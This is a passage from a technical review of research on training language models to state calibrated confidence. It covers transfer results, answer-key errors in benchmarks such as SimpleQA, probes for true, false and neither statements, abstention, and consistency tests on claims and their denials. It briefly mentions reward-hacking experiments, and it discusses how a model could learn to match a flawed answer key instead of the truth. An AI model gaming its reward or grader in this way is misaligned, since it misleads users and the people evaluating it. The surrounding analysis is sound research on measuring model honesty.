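| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | HotpotQA | Six datasets | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.21 |
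| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Mathematics | Five datasets | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA | MedQA | 0.86 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Lee and Lee, RLCR | Mathematics | Six datasets | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, RLCR | HotpotQA | Mathematics and factual questions | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.07 → 0.20 |
| Jenane and colleagues, Brier reward | TriviaQA and Natural Questions | GSM8K | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.33 |
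| Jenane and colleagues, precomputed target | TriviaQA and Natural Questions | GSM8K | 0.82 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Wu and colleagues, Brier reward | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.18 → 0.46 (smoothed) |

Lee and Lee trained RLCR again on the base model Damani and colleagues had used, and their results are less encouraging. RLCR's Brier score on new questions was 0.28 after training on mathematics and 0.27 after training on HotpotQA. Both are far better than the untrained model's score of just under 0.5, but worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. The same was true of the two other models they trained on mathematics, which scored 0.26 and 0.30. Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, scored 0.26, 0.23 and 0.25 on the three models, so it clearly beat the constant forecast on only one.

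The choice of test questions may explain some of the gap between these results and the 0.21 that Damani and colleagues reported for HotpotQA training, but not all of it, because Lee and Lee's version of RLCR was already worse at ranking its answers on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also had success with other models. Their HotpotQA-trained Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.17 on the six new datasets, and their OLMo-2-7B had 0.65 and 0.22. How well RLCR transfers evidently depends on details of the model and training that nobody has yet isolated.

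The results of Jenane and colleagues show the clearest difference between ranking and calibration. On GSM8K, their Brier-trained model and the model they trained towards a precomputed target had nearly the same AUROC, but their ECEs were 33 percent and 3 percent. The untrained model's ECE was 32 percent, or 22 percent when it reasoned before stating its uncertainty. So on this dataset the Brier reward made the model better at ranking its solutions but didn't improve its calibration. The precomputed target did very well, but GSM8K was the only new dataset in the comparison, and the Brier classifier's results on SimpleQA show that a single dataset can mislead.

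Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim for transfer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, tested it on SimpleQA, and concluded that calibration is a transferable "meta-skill" that does not depend on factual knowledge. Training substantially improved the model's AUROC on SimpleQA, from 0.56 to 0.70, and its Brier score, from 0.76 to 0.34.

But only 5.8 percent of the model's answers were correct. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.058 would have given a Brier score of 0.05, and assigning every answer 0.5 would have given 0.25. The model's accuracy and its calibration error of 0.46 imply that its average confidence was between 0.4 and 0.52. Its confidence had fallen, but the model was still far from recognising that nearly all its answers were wrong.

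The same study reports how often a cut-off at 0.5 leads to the right decision, which means keeping a correct answer or withholding an incorrect one. For the trained model, the decision was right 54 percent of the time. Only 6 percent of answers were correct, so withholding every answer would have been right 94 percent of the time. These figures imply that the cut-off withheld between 51 and 57 percent of the wrong answers, compared with at most 15 percent before training. That is a large gain, but the model still gave more than four in ten of its wrong answers at least a 50 percent chance of being true.

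Wu and colleagues point out that their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA is similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 0.45. The two models had similar errors despite very different accuracy and confidence. Gemini was right 54.5 percent of the time with stated confidence near 100 percent, while the small model was almost never right and its stated confidence was about 50 percent.

Another of their methods takes its confidence from the critic, a part of the PPO training algorithm that learns to predict the reward. Its calibration error on very hard mathematics problems was 0.06, the lowest of all the models they compared. On SimpleQA its error was 0.67, worse than the 0.46 of the model trained to state its confidence, though the critic's AUROC was slightly higher.

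Transfer varies even between similar datasets. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a method that trains models to answer or abstain. Its developers trained separate Llama models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and tested each on all three. The results varied with both the training and the test dataset. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), by the developers of a rival method, reports that on programming problems RLCR models stated only a few distinct confidences and gave the same ones to correct and incorrect answers.

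### What never changes

All the comparisons between question-answering datasets change the subject but keep nearly the same task. Damani and colleagues also tested their RLCR models with the same instructions they had used in training. The new questions ask for a name, a date, a number or a choice from a list, and each has one accepted answer. For four of the six datasets, a small language model compared the answer with the reference and replied "yes" or "no". The researchers gave it the final answer without the reasoning because the answers were short and objective.

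Lee and Lee's test questions include StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. It comes closer to testing judgements of falsity, because answering "no" can amount to denying a claim. But their main results combine it with GPQA and HotpotQA, and RLCR's average AUROC across the three was 0.53. Even on StrategyQA, the test ends once the model gives its answer and confidence, so the model never has to withdraw a claim it has made or decide whether to rely on one.

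## Does "incorrect" in these studies mean false?

All the statistics discussed so far compare a model's confidence with a mark of correct or incorrect. A rule or judge assigns the mark by deciding whether the response matches a reference answer. False answers are usually marked incorrect, but some can be marked correct, and true answers can be marked incorrect. Some answers are neither true nor false. A calibration reward can therefore teach a model to recognise falsity only to the extent that the marks distinguish false answers from others.

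### How an answer gets its mark

Damani and colleagues mark answers in three ways. On HotpotQA, the answer must match the reference text exactly. On mathematics, a program checks whether the answer and the reference are equal expressions. On TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges each answer.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use exact matching for multiple-choice questions, but on TriviaQA and QAMPARI they score an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a question has several accepted answers, they use the highest F1. They mark an answer correct if its F1 is above 0.5.

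The example of the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality shows how much the exact-match rule matters. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the RLCR model's answer, "French", is marked incorrect, as are the RLVR model's "American" and the base model's "Italian". Yet according to the reference, Sernas was French, so the RLCR model's answer is incomplete at worst. Given with confidence 0.4, it earns a reward of −0.16, but it would have earned 0.64 if the reference had been "French".

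Under the word-overlap rule, whether "French" is marked correct would depend on how the hyphen in "Lithuanian-born" is treated. If "Lithuanian-born" counts as one word, "French" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, so it is marked correct. If "Lithuanian-born" counts as two words, recall falls to 1/3 and F1 to exactly 0.5, so "French" is marked incorrect.

Grading by word overlap can also mark a false answer correct. One SimpleQA question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which is June 24, 1896. The answer "June 24, 1897" shares two of three words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.67 and the rule would accept it, although the year is wrong.

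Some answers marked incorrect make no claim, such as the "Unknown" that Tan and colleagues saw in their reward-hacking experiments. A matching rule gives that response the same mark as a false name. SimpleQA's own grading scheme has a separate grade for such answers, "not attempted", but a judge that can only reply "YES" or "NO" cannot give it.

### What the confidence predicts

RLCR's theorem concerns the chance that an answer matches the reference, so the confidence it rewards is a forecast of the mark. We can work out how that forecast relates to the truth. Let t be the chance that an answer is true, s the chance that the marking accepts a true answer, and f the chance that it accepts a false one. If the model cannot tell which answers the marking will get wrong, its best confidence is

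q = ts + (1 − t)f.

With perfect marking, the confidence a model should state equals its probability that the answer is true. Suppose instead that 90% of true answers and 6% of false answers are marked correct. The model should then state 0.9 when it is certain its answer is true and 0.06 when it is certain its answer is false. Its stated confidence would never fall below a strict cut-off of 0.05, however clearly it recognised a falsehood.

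Exact matching rarely accepts a false answer, but it rejects true answers worded differently from the reference. If a model gives an answer a 95 percent chance of being true, and a 40 percent chance of matching the reference's wording if it is true, it should state a confidence of about 0.38. Low confidence under exact matching can therefore mean that the answer is probably true but may not match the reference. The prompt in the Sernas example tells the model that its answer will be checked by exact match. But the model's written analysis mostly discusses whether Sernas was French or Italian, so its 0.4 seems to reflect real doubt about the fact.

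Marking errors also limit how well a truthful model can score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions, gets 120 right, and states a confidence of 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If the judge errs on 5 percent of the true answers and 5 percent of the false ones, it marks 114 true answers and 44 false ones as correct. The model's AUROC is 0.86, even though its confidences separate true answers from false ones perfectly. An AUROC of 1 would require it to predict the judge's mistakes as well.

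### How often are the marks wrong?

The most useful evidence concerns SimpleQA, which several calibration studies use to test transfer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced its 4,326 short questions, which were meant to be easy to mark reliably. Each question came with at least two web sources, supplied by different people. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) still reports incorrect reference answers, ambiguous questions and many near-duplicates in the set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

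They first removed duplicates and questions whose sources restrict automated crawling, and balanced the topics. They then used models with web search to compare the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions. The table shows one model's score through the stages that dealt with wrong or doubtful answer keys. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted.

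| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparing sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving conflicts on non-numerical questions | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After resolving conflicts on numerical questions | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |

After comparing the sources, the researchers removed 145 questions, or 11.9 percent. This is not an error rate for SimpleQA's keys, because some removed questions were ambiguous or had sources that disagreed, and the researchers corrected other wrong answers without removing the question. The earlier stages had also favoured questions that three leading models all got "wrong", which can happen when the key is bad. The share of bad keys in the full dataset is therefore probably lower.

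The last row is more informative because the questions stayed the same. Gemini's score rose by 1.9 points only because Haas and colleagues changed what counted as a match. SimpleQA's original grader required numbers to be correct to the last digit. It rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

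A more tolerant rule does not always make the marking more accurate. Another question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new key accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157, so an answer wrong by 100,000 would count as correct. That may be sensible when testing general knowledge, but it would teach a model to be confident in a claim that is false as stated.

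Haas and colleagues also had the automatic grader grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. These included correct answers that added information or corrected an assumption in the question, and responses that hedged or reported that no information existed. This procedure finds patterns but does not estimate how often the grader errs. Still, correcting an assumption is one way to recognise a falsehood, so a grader that handles such corrections unreliably is a particular problem for measuring that ability.

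*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the model that RLCR uses as a judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a different task, deciding whether a response declined to give a definite answer. The model agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. RLCR's task of comparing two short answers is probably easier, so the judge may well do better there.

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because they found that errors by the checking program could be significant and could destabilise training. They expected the program to check numerical answers almost perfectly. This restriction removes most disputes over wording but does not correct wrong reference answers.

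Changing the marks on a share x of the answers can change ECE by at most x, since the confidences and bins stay the same and only the accuracy within each bin changes. This bound shows which published results are vulnerable to errors in the answer keys. RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.34. Even if 11.9 percent of the keys were wrong and the model had given the true answer to each of those questions, correcting the keys would leave an ECE of at least 0.22, so wrong keys cannot explain the model's poor calibration there.

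The bound is less reassuring when the measured calibration error is small. If exact matching wrongly rejected a tenth of RLCR's answers on HotpotQA, about 72 percent of its answers would be true, rather than the 62 percent marked correct. The model's confidence would then be roughly ten points too low, despite an ECE of 0.03 against the answer key.

### Would confidence follow the truth or the key?

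Most reference answers are correct, so a model that predicts the reference answer will usually predict the truth too. To find out which of the two it has learned, researchers need questions where the reference answer is known to be wrong and the true answer is well established. They could show the model each question with each of the two answers and record its confidence. In the main RLCR and Rewarding Doubt results, confidence is graded against the reference answer, so a model that followed the reference answer would score better on these questions than one that followed the truth.

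Suppose someone compiled a geography dataset and often entered a country's largest city as its capital, so the answer key for Australia is "Sydney". Under RLCR, a model that answers "Canberra" with confidence 0.95 earns −0.90, and one that answers "Sydney" with the same confidence earns 0.998. With enough such examples, training would teach the model to give the largest city. On test questions from the same compiler, its accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC could all be excellent.

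This happens only if the errors in the answer key follow a pattern. If they were scattered at random, the model could not predict which answers were marked wrongly, and it would do best to moderate its confidence everywhere. Outdated references, popular misconceptions and conventions about wording produce patterned errors.

The test also needs questions to which the model knows the true answer. Otherwise, its confidence in the key's answer could reflect a common misconception that the model learned before calibration training. Researchers could choose questions that the model answers truthfully before calibration training, then check whether its confidence has moved towards the key afterwards.

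This requirement makes SimpleQA a poor source for small models. RLCR's model answered 12.1 percent of SimpleQA correctly. Even if all 145 questions that Haas and colleagues removed had a wrong answer in the key and a known true answer, the model would probably know only about 18 of the true answers. An easier dataset or a larger model would give a better test.

Researchers could also train one copy of a model on a clean answer key and another on a key with a pattern of errors planted in one subject. They would then question both copies about that subject, in the usual test format and in ordinary conversation. If the second copy answered "Sydney" only in the test format, it would have learned which answer the marking rewards in that setting. If it also answered "Sydney" in conversation, training would have changed its answer more generally.

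The most direct test would ask the model for two probabilities: that its answer will be marked correct, and that the answer is true. A calibration reward uses only the first. For "Sydney", a model that understood the difference could give 0.95 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

Models may not keep such questions apart. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) cites experiments by Suzgun and colleagues (2025) in which language models reasoned inconsistently about belief and knowledge and failed to separate what they believe from what is factually true. The distinction matters whenever a user holds a false belief. If someone says, "I believe Sydney is the capital of Australia", a model should be able to affirm that they believe it while denying that Sydney is the capital.

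An answer key records what its compiler took to be true, so an answer can disagree with the key without being false. A model that treats every disagreement as an error would have no way to represent a mistaken key. Calibration rewards give a model no reason to distinguish disagreement from error, because training always counts a disagreement with the key as an error.

### Claims that are neither true nor false for the model

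Even with a perfect answer key, a model can give a claim low confidence either because it has good evidence that the claim is false or because it has no evidence about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and see that this is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no evidence for or against it.

They therefore sort claims into three classes, based on what the model learned in training. A claim is true for the model if its probability, given that knowledge, reaches some threshold, and false if the probability of its denial reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it is neither.

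On the graded view, these definitions add nothing. If both thresholds are 0.9, "neither" means a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do not assume that a model's internal support for a claim and for its denial add up to 1. On their account both can be low, which a single number cannot express.

The study tested whether statements that are true, false or neither produce different patterns in a model's activations. It used simple statements about two things, roughly half of which contain the word "not". The "neither" statements use invented names that a model should never have seen.

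| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Many earlier probes read only the activations at the last token, often a full stop, and sort every statement into true or false. The new probe, sAwMIL, uses every token. Its training procedure first selects the tokens that best indicate a statement's class, then keeps only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a linear classifier on them. There are three such classifiers, each separating one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and a final step combines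 their scores into probabilities. A statistical correction lets the probe return more than one label when no single class is clear enough.

Across 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes built for two classes often confidently labelled "neither" statements as true or false. sAwMIL carried over to new subjects better than the other probes. Asking the models directly did not work well either. Models tended to overuse one label when given the three options as a multiple-choice question, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often.

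The internal directions for true and false were not exact opposites. Their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they span, was 1.93 for sAwMIL; it would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line. Three classes arranged in a triangle would also produce directions that are not opposite, so the result suggests that "neither" has a separate position instead of lying halfway between false and true.

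Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use the truth direction. They shifted a model's activations along it just before the word that completes a statement, then compared the change in the correct word's probability with the change from a random shift of the same length. The difference was 0.44 in standardised units for the three-class probe and 0.16 for a simple two-class probe. Another two-class probe classified statements less well but reached 0.41, so this test alone does not favour the three-class account.

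The main weakness is the invented names. A probe could separate "Staakess" from "Mâcon" because "Staakess" is unfamiliar, without detecting anything about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown or ambiguous facts. They also studied ordinary public models, so their results don't show what calibration training does to these signals.

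Still, the three classes capture a distinction that the confidence figures omit. Suppose a model is asked where Bissau is and answers "Congo" with a confidence of 0.05. It may have learned that Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, or it may never have encountered the name. The confidence is well calibrated in both cases, but the model has grounds for denying that Bissau is in Congo only in the first.

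### Questions with no answer to find

The calibration studies mostly use questions that have an accepted answer. Kirichenko and colleagues drew on 20 datasets to collect more than 35,000 questions that have no accepted answer, and tested whether 20 models would abstain. They count a response as abstaining if it avoids a definite answer, for example by admitting ignorance, asking for details or pointing out what is wrong with the question.

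The questions in the six categories have no answer for different reasons. Perhaps nobody knows the answer, it has changed since the model was trained, or it depends on personal opinion. The context may lack a necessary detail, or the user's intention may be unclear. The remaining category contains questions with a false premise.

In one of their examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. No definite dose is justified without knowing the dog's weight, but the answer "100 milligrams" is still true if the dog weighs 20 kilograms and false otherwise.

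Other questions have no such hidden fact. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of theirs by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics problems. If a problem no longer includes the number of apples Maya had, no fact determines how many she has left.

Damani and colleagues made RLCR's training data in a similar way, by removing supporting paragraphs from HotpotQA questions, but they kept the original reference answers. This makes sense for a question about a real actor's nationality, which does not depend on the paragraph. But it does not teach the model that some questions have no answer, because every question in that dataset has one.

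Ordinary training for correctness seems to make this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. In another series of models, the RLVR stage also reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers encourages models to give definite answers.

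Larger models did not do noticeably better. Results varied far more by dataset, from almost perfect abstention on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of incomplete medical cases. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while thinking and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports experiments indicating that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly.

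Questions with false premises come closest to testing whether a model recognises falsity, because the right response is to deny the premise. AbstentionBench includes several sets of these questions, such as FalseQA and (QA)². OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on two of them, but not on the benchmark as a whole.

The question "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won only two. A model that answers "1921" with a confidence of 0.02 receives an almost perfect Brier penalty of 0.0004, but it does not correct the premise. The good response, that she never won a third, contains no year and might not match any reference. If the marking rejected that response, a model that was rightly confident in it would receive a large penalty.

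### One confidence, three kinds of doubt

A single confidence can therefore stand for very different situations. Suppose a model states 0.5 for each of these answers.

| Question | Answer | Why the model states 0.5 | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the municipality of Motavita in Colombia founded? | 1816 | It half remembers the date and hesitates between 1816 and 1861 | Look it up |
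| Did Marlowe have a hand in the *Henry VI* plays? | Yes | Scholars disagree | Explain the dispute |
| How many apples does Maya have left? (The numbers are missing.) | 7 | It has met similar problems where the answer was 7 | Point out that the question has no answer |

The first answer is true, since SimpleQA gives 1816 as the date, and the model's uncertainty is about its own memory. For the second, 0.5 may be a fair summary of the evidence, but a reader can't tell from the number that experts have studied the matter and still disagree. The third answer deserves no confidence as a statement about Maya, because there is no fact for it to match.

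ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat all three kinds of question alike. If there are 20 questions of each kind and half the answers in each group match the key, the model's constant confidence of 0.5 equals its accuracy, giving an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. Even answers to the apple problems could match the key if the dataset kept the references from before the numbers disappeared. Replacing all the date questions with apple problems would not change any of these statistics.

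The metrics can reward a model for noticing that a question has no answer, provided the test includes such questions and its answer key marks them properly. If the reference for the apple problems were "cannot be determined", all 20 numerical answers would be incorrect, accuracy over the 60 questions would fall to 33 percent, and the model would look overconfident. It could bring its ECE back to 0 by stating 0.33 for everything, with a Brier score of 0.22. If instead it recognised the apple problems and gave those answers a confidence of 0, its Brier score would be 0.17 and its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But it would still express that a question has no answer with the same 0 that it uses for a plain falsehood.

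A test would reveal more if it asked separately for the model's confidence in a claim and in its denial. For the half-remembered founding date, the model should state 0.5 for each. Both numbers should be near 0 for the claim that Maya has seven apples left, because nothing makes it true or false. The two numbers still would not distinguish the founding date from the disputed authorship, since 0.5 and 0.5 may be reasonable for both. To distinguish them, the test would also have to ask what the doubt is about and whether looking up the answer could settle it.

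## Does the model judge the claim, or only how hard the question is?

The calibration studies collect only one answer and one confidence per question, so a forecaster that sees only the question can look about as good as RLCR. Researchers can get a second confidence by swapping the answer while keeping the question, by pairing a claim with its denial, or by asking about mutually exclusive answers. When a model rates a claim and its denial separately, the two confidences can contradict each other. Checking for this, or adding up confidences in mutually exclusive answers, requires no answer key, so marking errors cannot distort the result.

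### Swapping the answer

In an answer-swap test, researchers choose questions with well-established answers. They put a correct answer where the model's own answer would normally go, record the model's confidence, and then do the same with a plausible incorrect answer. The simplest score is the average drop in confidence from the correct answer to the incorrect one. Calculating AUROC within each question also helps, because the model then can't raise its score by recognising which questions are hard.

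A model passes if it gives 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a drop of 0.85, and fails if it gives 0.6 to both, a drop of 0. If it gave the right and wrong answers equal confidence on every question, its within-question AUROC would be 0.5, even if its ordinary AUROC were 0.71.

Some of the answers the model judges should be its own. If it attempts a question 16 times, researchers can compare its confidence in the right and wrong attempts. This works only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so other answers should come from an answer key, a person or another model. The wrong answers need to be about as familiar to the model as the right ones, or it may give them low confidence just because they are unusual.

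Testing reasoning models takes extra care. If the written reasoning argues for Canberra and someone changes only the final answer to "Sydney", low confidence may reflect the mismatch rather than the falsehood. To avoid this, researchers can remove the reasoning or supply an equally fluent argument for Sydney. Rewarding Doubt is easier to test because its training already holds the answer fixed.

### What swapping shows in ordinary models

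In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran something close to this test on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They had the models rate every option in turn for questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. They measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of the word "true" when the model judged whether the answer was correct. The true-or-false method dates from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022).

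One option in four is correct, so a forecaster that gave every option 0.25 would have a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. In the usual chat format, only one of the six models, Llama 3.1 70B (0.1825), beat this with the true-or-false method, and none did with percentages. Four of the six had beaten it with the true-or-false method before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

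Qwen3 30B chose the correct option 83 percent of the time, yet its Brier score was 0.637 when it rated the options by percentage. Even if it had given the correct options zero confidence, its average confidence in the wrong ones would have to be above 0.5. If it gave the correct options nearly full confidence, its average for the wrong ones was about 0.9. So a model can be good at picking the right answer and still express high confidence in wrong answers it is shown.

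The researchers also showed each option once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 0.16 on average with the true-or-false method, 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with phrases. A swap test therefore has to present both answers in the same role. If "Canberra" appears as the model's reply and "Sydney" as the user's suggestion, a 0.2 drop in confidence might be due entirely to the change of role.

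*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the model. Tests that substituted different answers showed that these components respond to whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably, so the overconfidence seems to come partly from how the model reports its confidence, which is separate from what it knows.

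### The nearest evidence on calibration-trained models

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's confidence varies more across solutions to a question than across analyses of one solution. RLCR therefore cannot be basing its confidence on the question alone, because it would then give rival answers equal confidence. Its confidence in a fixed solution was mostly stable, and averaging over several analyses improved the Brier score only modestly.

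However, different solutions can reach the same answer. Suppose the model answers "French" in all 16 attempts at Jacques Sernas's nationality. In eight it finds a helpful sentence and states a confidence of 0.7, and in the other eight it finds nothing and states 0.3. Its confidence varies, but we can't tell from this whether it would doubt "Italian". RLCR's success with confidence-weighted voting suggests that some of the variation favours correct answers, but it doesn't show how much.

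The researchers could test this with data they already have. For their consistency checks, they averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer to a question. Comparing the correct answer's average with those of incorrect answers to the same question would amount to a swap test on the model's own answers.

The table shows how much higher the average confidence of Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER models was on questions the models got right than on those they got wrong, both before reasoning and after answering. The three datasets are outside the models' mathematics training.

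| Dataset | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 30B model, before | 30B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| GPQA | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| SimpleQA | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The models clearly learn something by attempting the question, but part of what they learn may be about the question rather than the claim. When asked when the Colombian municipality of San Eduardo was founded, the smaller model began with a confidence of 0.8. It then wrote that it had no founding date stored, guessed 1730, and ended at 0.3. Having no stored date is an equally good reason to doubt any other year, including the right one.

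The same model started with a confidence of 0.2 when asked whose secretary Della Street was. Its reasoning then included the fact that she worked for the fictional lawyer Perry Mason, and its final confidence was 0.9. This time the evidence supported a particular name. A swap test could show whether the model's confidence would be lower if the answer were replaced with "Ellery Queen", a fictional detective.

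A forecast can be useful even if it doesn't depend on the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes having the model read ten questions and estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. Using this method on the same model would give a baseline for how much of its confidence comes from the questions alone.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the paper measured confidence from the models' words before training and from a probe afterwards. Even a correlation of 0.73 could come from judging how hard the questions are, whether the answers are correct, or both.

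Nobody seems to have published a dedicated answer-swap test on a model trained with a calibration reward, though one would be easy to miss in such a new field.

### A claim and its denial

To test negation, researchers ask for the model's confidence in a claim and in its denial, using separate conversations so that it cannot get the second number by subtracting the first from 1. The score is the average absolute difference between the sum of the two confidences and 1, so sums above and below 1 do not cancel. Counting how often the model affirms both statements or rejects both is also useful.

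A model passes if its confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's denial add up to 1, as when it gives 0.9 to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.1 to the denial. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.6, it fails by 0.3 and rates both as more likely true than false. RLCR models report confidence in their answer rather than in the claim, so their numbers may need converting. For example, a model that answers "no" with confidence 0.9 when asked whether the denial is true has a confidence of 0.1 in the denial.

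If confidence is defined by betting, a model with 0.7 confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.6 confidence that it isn't would pay $1.30 in total for two bets, one on each claim. Exactly one bet would win, so the model would get back $1 and lose $0.30 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this idea to test models' forecasts about events constructed from stock returns. It calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. The models were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

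*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applies the negation test to one model whose developer says it was trained for calibration. The model is Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe describes the training only as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, so we do not know whether the reward uses a proper scoring rule. The paper compares Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose model.

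The experiment used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For the sentence pairs, the labels were that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen was asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of a claim and its denial. Its confidence was measured both from the probability that its reply would begin with "yes" and from a probability it wrote out.

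| Model and measure | Average distance from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both affirmed | Pairs with both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Jev was the most consistent, though not perfectly so. Its answers vary slightly when someone repeats a question, but that would account for a distance of only about 0.013. The distance was largest when Jev was unsure, averaging 0.142 when its confidence in the claim was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when its confidence was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. So when Jev comes close to rejecting a claim, it usually comes close to affirming the denial as well.

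Qwen's "yes" probabilities for a claim and its denial did not add up to 1. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, they averaged 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 for the claim that it did not. Low confidence in a claim therefore did not guarantee high confidence in its denial. Qwen's written probabilities showed the opposite error, more often affirming both statements, so part of the problem lies in how researchers measure confidence.

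Jev's greater certainty does not fully explain the difference between the models. On 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen gave the claim similar probabilities, Jev's average distance was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. But we can't credit calibration training with this advantage, because Jev's design is secret and Li and colleagues had no version from before the training to compare it with. They also cite work in which methods that reduced calibration error left logical inconsistencies unchanged.

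Wording may explain some of Jev's remaining inconsistency. Saying that one of the three labels does not apply means the same as saying that one of the other two does, yet Jev's answers to these two versions differed by 0.060 on average. That is nearly as large as its error on negation, and there was no paraphrase test to separate the two effects.

The study also includes a rough swap test, in which the item stays the same while the proposed label changes. Jev gave the reference label the highest probability for 63.8 percent of items. A forecaster that saw only the question, not the proposed label, would do so for about a third. This shows that Jev can judge a proposed label against a text it has been given, but not whether it could judge an answer from memory, such as whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney.

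### Answers that exclude one another

The third test covers rival answers to a question with only one correct answer. Researchers ask the model about each answer separately and add up its confidences. The total should not exceed 1, and it should equal 1 if the list covers every possibility. If the question is Australia's capital, a model that gives 0.90 to Canberra, 0.05 to Sydney and 0.03 to Melbourne passes, with a total of 0.98. A model that gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 fails, with a total of 1.5. The answers must exclude one another, which "French" and "Lithuanian-born French" do not.

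Damani and colleagues ran a version of this test on RLCR. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were near 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on other datasets.

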